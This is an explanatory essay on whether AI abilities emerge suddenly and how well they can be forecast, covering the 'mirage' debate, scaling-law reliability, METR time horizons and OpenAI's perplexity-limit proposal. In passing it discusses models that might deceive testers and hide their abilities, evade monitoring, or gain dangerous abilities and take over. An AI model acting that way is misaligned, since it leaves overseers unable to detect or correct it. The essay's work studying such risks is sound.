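In the hurdle example from Boaz Barak's post on Windows on Theory, the height of the jump is obviously the thing to measure. Barak also describes cases in which researchers had to find the right measure inside the network. He and his colleagues trained networks on parities, where the network must work out whether the number of ones in certain positions of a string is odd or even. The error and the loss both dropped abruptly, but the network's weights on the relevant positions had been growing more gradually. Other researchers found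 a similar measure of hidden progress for grokking, in which a small network goes from chance to perfect accuracy on new examples long after it has learned its training examples. These results give some hope of detecting an ability before test scores improve. But Barak and his colleagues knew which positions mattered because they had designed the task, and nobody has equivalent knowledge for hacking or deception.

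A commenter who linked to Wei's reply said that an ability's emergence is a mirage if someone can extrapolate a smooth surrogate metric to predict correctly whether the model now in training will have the ability. Otherwise, the commenter's answer to the question in the paper's title was no, by Betteridge's law, the joke that any headline ending in a question mark can be answered that way.

### Readers who partly agreed

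One reader was "so torn" about the paper. The reader thought it reasonably argued that people overrate many claims of emergence and can manipulate metrics to fit a story. But the reader also thought the title and abstract overclaimed, because small models cannot use chain of thought or learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, and because accuracy is sometimes the right metric. The abstract calls existing claims of emergence "creations of the researcher's analyses", which is stronger than the tests on GPT-3 and LaMDA support. The disclaimer that models may still have emergent abilities comes much later in the paper.

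Another reader strongly upvoted the post to draw attention to the paper, but objected to Barnett's suggestion that it counted against discontinuous understanding, calling it "very weak evidence" on that point. The reader saw a practical use for the paper, because people who assume that deception will emerge without warning won't look for early signs of it. The paper suggested ways to look: more continuous metrics, larger test sets and more large models to sample. The Decoder, a technology news site, also wrote that the work could be good news for alignment research.

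The advice to use larger test sets is the easiest to follow, and it matters because a small set can easily miss a rare ability. Finding a continuous metric for deception is harder, as the reader acknowledged. A model that can deceive its testers might also hide that ability, which isn't a problem when testing four-digit sums.

One commenter drew on the "quanta" theory of neural scaling, which holds that a model acquires many small, separate skills. Borrowing terms from genetics, the commenter called a task monogenic if it depends on a single skill and polygenic if it draws on many. Performance should jump on a monogenic task and improve smoothly on a polygenic one, as each skill adds a little. Skills can also depend on one another, so a skill that requires two others won't appear until the model has both, however steadily the rest improve. This explains why re-scoring might smooth the results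 on some tasks and not others, but it gives forecasters no way to identify which tasks are which.

In 2025, a commenter suggested that most emergent abilities had come from test questions leaking into the training data, an explanation they called "even more deflationary". They thought people had underestimated how much was on the internet and how much of it GPT-3 and GPT-4 had been trained on. As evidence, they quoted a post about AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest. Small models scored 25–50% the day after the contest, though the post's author had expected them to get almost nothing right. The author then found a problem identical to question 1 on Quora, and close matches for questions 3 and 5 on a mathematics forum.

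This shows how hard it is to keep a test free of leaks, but it does little to explain emergence. The leak seems to have helped small models, whereas an emergent ability is one that small models lack. For leaked answers to produce a jump, larger models would have to have memorised answers that smaller ones had not. That could happen on tests such as two-digit multiplication, which has only 8,100 ordered pairs of numbers, many of which a large model might have seen. But four-digit addition has 81 million ordered pairs, too many for memorisation to be a likely explanation. The post's author also accepted that a model that solves a near-copy of a problem it has seen may still be generalising.

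### Sudden danger from gradual progress

A later LessWrong post, written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, accepted that progress is gradual but argued that danger could still arrive quickly. It defended a story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in which an AI gains several dangerous abilities and takes over. Critics had objected that language models improve too steadily for that. The post replied that an AI gaining one IQ point a day would still go from sometimes outwitting people to reliably outwitting them in a fairly short time.

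The post's main example was programming. By its account, Anthropic's models went from somewhat useful to revolutionary in the nine months to November 2025, without any new paradigm. It also used a chess example from Andy Jones of Anthropic. Chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. In 2000, a grandmaster could expect to beat a computer in 90% of games, and ten years later to lose 90%.

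The chess figures aren't quite consistent. By the usual Elo formula, a fall from a 90% expected score to 10% takes a change of about 760 points, or 15 years at 50 points a year. The broader point still holds, since even 15 years is short compared with 40. But chess also shows that a sudden change can be predictable. Anyone with the rating trend and the formula could have estimated when computers would overtake grandmasters. The post compares the ability to outwit humanity to a chess rating, but nobody has a rating for that ability or a formula for converting such a rating into a chance of success.

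The post discusses whether dangerous abilities might arrive one at a time, which would let people study each before the next appeared. It argues that this probably wouldn't help much, because people may not be tracking some of the abilities, and if one arrives late, the others will have had longer to grow stronger.

### Which risk arguments the comments affect

Most of the thread concerns the argument that developers may get no warning. The S-curves and the dispute over hindsight concern whether anyone can forecast a test score, while Gwern's comment and the pathogen example concern whether a correct forecast would reveal the danger. A developer needs both a correct forecast and a score that reveals the danger, and the paper's defenders had shown at most that forecasting the score might be possible. The proposals to watch deception, the order of abilities or a network's internal progress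 all aim to give an earlier warning.

Fewer comments bear on the argument about a sudden takeoff. If leaked questions or harsh metrics caused the reported jumps, those jumps are not evidence that understanding arrives suddenly. Some of it could still arrive suddenly where skills depend on one another. Yudkowsky's shell-game comparison and the post on gradual progress make the takeoff argument less dependent on benchmarks, because both allow every measured trend to be smooth. Rapid improvement in programming over nine months is still much slower than a sudden takeoff, or "foom".

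The commenters barely discussed the sharp left turn. An early test for deception might reveal that an AI's alignment was failing as its abilities grew, but none of the arguments about metrics is relevant to whether alignment generalises as far as capabilities do.

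## Attempts to predict abilities before they appear

The paper's defenders and critics on LessWrong both thought a successful forecast would be better evidence than another redrawn curve. Since then, some researchers have tried to use small models to forecast what a larger model trained the same way can do. Others have extended trends across the models that companies release from year to year, which is riskier because companies keep changing how they train them.

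### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) argues that multiple-choice scores are still hard to forecast, even though loss is so regular, because they depend on the wrong options as well as the right one. Its nine authors include all three from the mirage paper, which came out a year earlier.

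Scoring starts with the probability the model gives to the right option, out of everything it could write next. This probability rises fairly steadily with training compute. The scorer then drops everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. Multiple choice grade depends only on which option then has the highest probability. A model that gives the right option 40% gets a 1 if the three wrong options have 20% each, and a 0 if one of them has the other 60%.

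Suppose four models of increasing size answer the same four-option question, with these invented probabilities:

| Model | Right option | Tempting wrong option | Each other wrong option | Right option's share of the four | Grade | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 5% | 6% | 2% | 33% | 0 | 0.64 |
| Second | 15% | 25% | 5% | 30% | 0 | 0.76 |
| Third | 35% | 45% | 5% | 39% | 0 | 0.63 |
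| Largest | 48% | 42% | 3% | 50% | 1 | 0.44 |

The probability of the right option rises sevenfold across the first three models, but the grade stays at 0 because the probability of the tempting wrong option rises too. The Brier score, where lower is better, gets worse from the smallest model to the second. Even a perfect forecast of the right option's probability would not be enough to predict when the grade would change.

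Schaeffer and colleagues ran five families of models on twelve benchmarks and measured how strongly the score on each question correlated with compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the probability of the right answer. That share fell to 40% when they counted only the listed options. Switching to the Brier score made little difference, and switching to accuracy (the average of the 0-or-1 grades) lowered the share further.

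This result matters to the mirage debate because the Brier score, which the 2023 paper had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear, did not make scores predictable. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either, since a shift in probability between two wrong options matters only if one of them is competing with the right answer. The researchers suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but they left that for others to attempt. Probabilities on right and wrong options do tend to rise together, which gives some hope, but for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by orders of magnitude.

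### How often small models predict large ones

Wei had challenged the critics to find a surrogate metric that predicts the score people care about. The most popular candidate is the loss on ordinary text. In the best case, a task score follows a simple formula:

y = a·exp(c·x) + b

Here x is the loss, y is the score, and researchers fit a, b and c to results from small models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, went up and down, showed no trend, were too noisy to read, or jumped.

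Even the 39% are fits to already trained models, not forecasts. Some of the failures, though, may be due more to the experiments than to the models. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two studies had in common and found that three gave different results in each. CommonsenseQA scores varied irregularly in one study but followed a smooth curve in the other. BoolQ scores seemed to have no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The other study covered a wider range and showed a trend.

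Forecasters can choose the wrong text for measuring loss, as well as the wrong metric. Models trained on one web dataset looked better on a conversational question-answering test than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

Some attempts have succeeded. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that as long as the training data stay the same, loss corresponds to ability even when the model's size, design, training settings or way of splitting text into tokens changes. *Small-Scale Experiments*, a review from August 2026, reports this result but describes the wider record as mixed, and says that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity without removing it.

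Forecasts also work better for averages than for individual tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a study that found clearer trends when it combined dozens of benchmarks. Such forecasts are useful to a company deciding whether a training run is worth the money, but less useful to someone worried about one dangerous ability, which could jump without much effect on the average.

### The role of chance in training

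These forecasts all assume that models of the same size, trained on the same data, will turn out roughly the same. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training small networks on addition from hundreds of random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as a network's starting weights. The networks were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on adding 40-digit ones.

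At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had not. The share that succeeded mostly grew gradually with size. Someone who trained only one network at each size could see a steady rise or a sudden jump, depending on the random seeds.

Suppose the chance of success rises gradually across four model sizes, from 10% to 30%, 60% and 90%. A developer who trains one model of each size might still see an abrupt jump, with the two smallest models failing and the two largest succeeding. Another developer using the same data and methods might see the jump one size later.

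To check whether exact match had created the two groups, the researchers then replaced it with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token in the answer. The groups were still there. This counts against the stronger mirage claim, that a smooth metric removes the jump. The results also count against the idea that an ability arrives at one fixed scale, because no network succeeded below a minimum size, but most did not succeed until they were well above it.

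Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and randomly reset part of the top layers in each. They then trained the copies further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. With 5% MMLU questions in the mix, most copies scored near zero. With 10%, the copies split into two groups, one that stayed near zero and one that scored at least 25%, the score for guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies did about as well as guessing or better. A model three times as large consistently reached that level with only 10%.

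The copies that scored near zero had failed to answer in the multiple-choice format at all, so this jump mostly reflects the modest ability to pick a letter. The copies were also relearning something the original model could already do. Still, the two groups remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tracked Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters through training, with ten random starts at each size. Some abilities appeared abruptly, at unpredictable moments, when a model learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to for a task.

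These models are all small, and larger ones may be more consistent, since success becomes more likely with size. If chance also matters for frontier models, the best possible forecast for a single expensive training run would be a probability. A developer could still act on a 30% chance that the next model will be able to do something dangerous. But estimating that probability takes many runs, and companies rarely train the same large model twice.

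### METR's trend in task length

The best-known forecast across successive models comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. It measures each model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers pay skilled people to do most of the tasks, run each model on the tasks several times, and fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time humans need. They then plot the horizons against the models' release dates.

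In January 2026, METR (2026) updated the trend with a larger set of tasks. It found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, almost the same as in the old estimate. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. In a year, a five-hour horizon would grow to about 18 hours on the slower trend and about 35 on the faster one.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts predicting in mid-January that the best model's time horizon would grow from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year, with a range from 15 to 40. Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra, who was by then working at METR, thought the forecast much too conservative. But the 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do most of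 the tasks and few long ones remained.

People had also overestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen reasonable arguments that much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, might raise horizons to eight hours by August 2025. Horizons did not reach that length, and progress "didn't involve any very large jumps". On this measure, people have mostly been surprised by how fast or slow progress was.

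The trend has sped up, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared different curves by how well they predicted data held back from the fit. Three of its four measures of ability showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by models that reason at length before answering. On Epoch AI's own index of general ability, the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as it had in the two years before. A careful forecaster who extrapolated a straight line in early 2024 would have predicted too little progress, and could not have foreseen the acceleration from the line alone.

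METR's scale, like the scales in the LessWrong thread, raises the question of whether a jump in score reflects the AI or the measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, so talk of big leaps or small steps can reflect the measure more than the AI.

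The estimated doubling time is more robust than the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times as large as the difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The check supports the estimated slope, but predicting when models will reach a particular level also requires the horizon.

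Measuring the newest models has become harder. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI, they found none of the tests useful.

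The result also depends on whether models are allowed to reason in writing. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that without chain of thought, models like GPT-5.5 have a time horizon of about three minutes, and that this horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. A forecaster who tracked only this measure would have missed most of what reasoning models can do.

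### Forecasting hacking

METR's trend gave some warning of hacking, the example used in the thread. The task set includes cybersecurity, programming and machine learning. Once METR first published the trend in March 2025, its measurements gave people reason to expect that models would soon complete longer technical tasks, including some that security experts do.

METR's main figure pools cybersecurity tasks with other tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but very different time horizons, so the pooled horizon could be far from the one for hacking alone. The tasks are also self-contained and automatically scored, and models do worse on messier work. The thread's defender wanted to know how much training a model would need to become competent at hacking. METR plots the horizon against date rather than training compute, and a reader would still have to decide how long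 a task must be to resemble an attack on a well-defended system.

A horizon also doesn't predict which tasks a model will complete. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Two models with the same horizon could differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

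### Who got the last 18 months right

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

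Todd's own forecasts were also too slow, even though Todd extended trends, which Barnett had hoped would let people forecast abilities. In March 2025, Todd expected the main drivers of progress, including reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before they answer, to keep working through 2028. So far they have, but progress outpaced the figures Todd gave for the end of 2026 if the trend continued.

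*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, instead expected faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on its numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to about 75%. Informed people therefore foresaw much of what happened, but they disagreed about when it would happen and had no agreed way to tell beforehand whose trend to trust.

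### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in predicting text drives progress in AI (Pachocki, 2026). He published OpenAI's own figures to encourage others to do the same. He also proposed that developers agree on "common limits" on AI development, based partly on perplexity, which the thread's sceptics had found uninformative, and partly on other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until people had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

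overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A Chinese news report, 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, adds that major new abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics appeared below 0.8.

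This partly answers Gwern's question about what score a model needs before it can hack computers. But OpenAI published the answer after its models had the ability. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but admits, "I don’t know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). Gwern's imaginary forecaster likewise could extend the line but could not name the next ability.

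Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted OpenAI's data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Perplexity falls smoothly with scale, but people on both sides of the thread had tended to assume it also fell smoothly over time.

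Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But companies then train models further with reinforcement learning, whose effects the loss does not measure. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored only 137, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report.

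Those figures make the thread's dispute harder to resolve. The sceptics had complained that nobody knew which abilities went with which perplexity. Kaplan's examples suggest that this relationship changes as companies improve the later stages of training, so a chart of past abilities against perplexity would go out of date.

Kaplan also objects to the limit itself. According to oaoage, companies could shift their figures by changing the training data or the test format, and the limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

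Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Across 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, ability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did among the best such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov stresses is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Perplexity is still somewhat useful for predicting ability, since together with release date it accounted for 90% of the variation.

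Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept most of the objections and add that companies could cheat the limit. For example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but might miss subtler ones. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in place, then advance very quickly once it was lifted. They support the proposal anyway, because they think that AI progress should slow down now and that improving a flawed standard companies have already adopted would be easier than starting without one.
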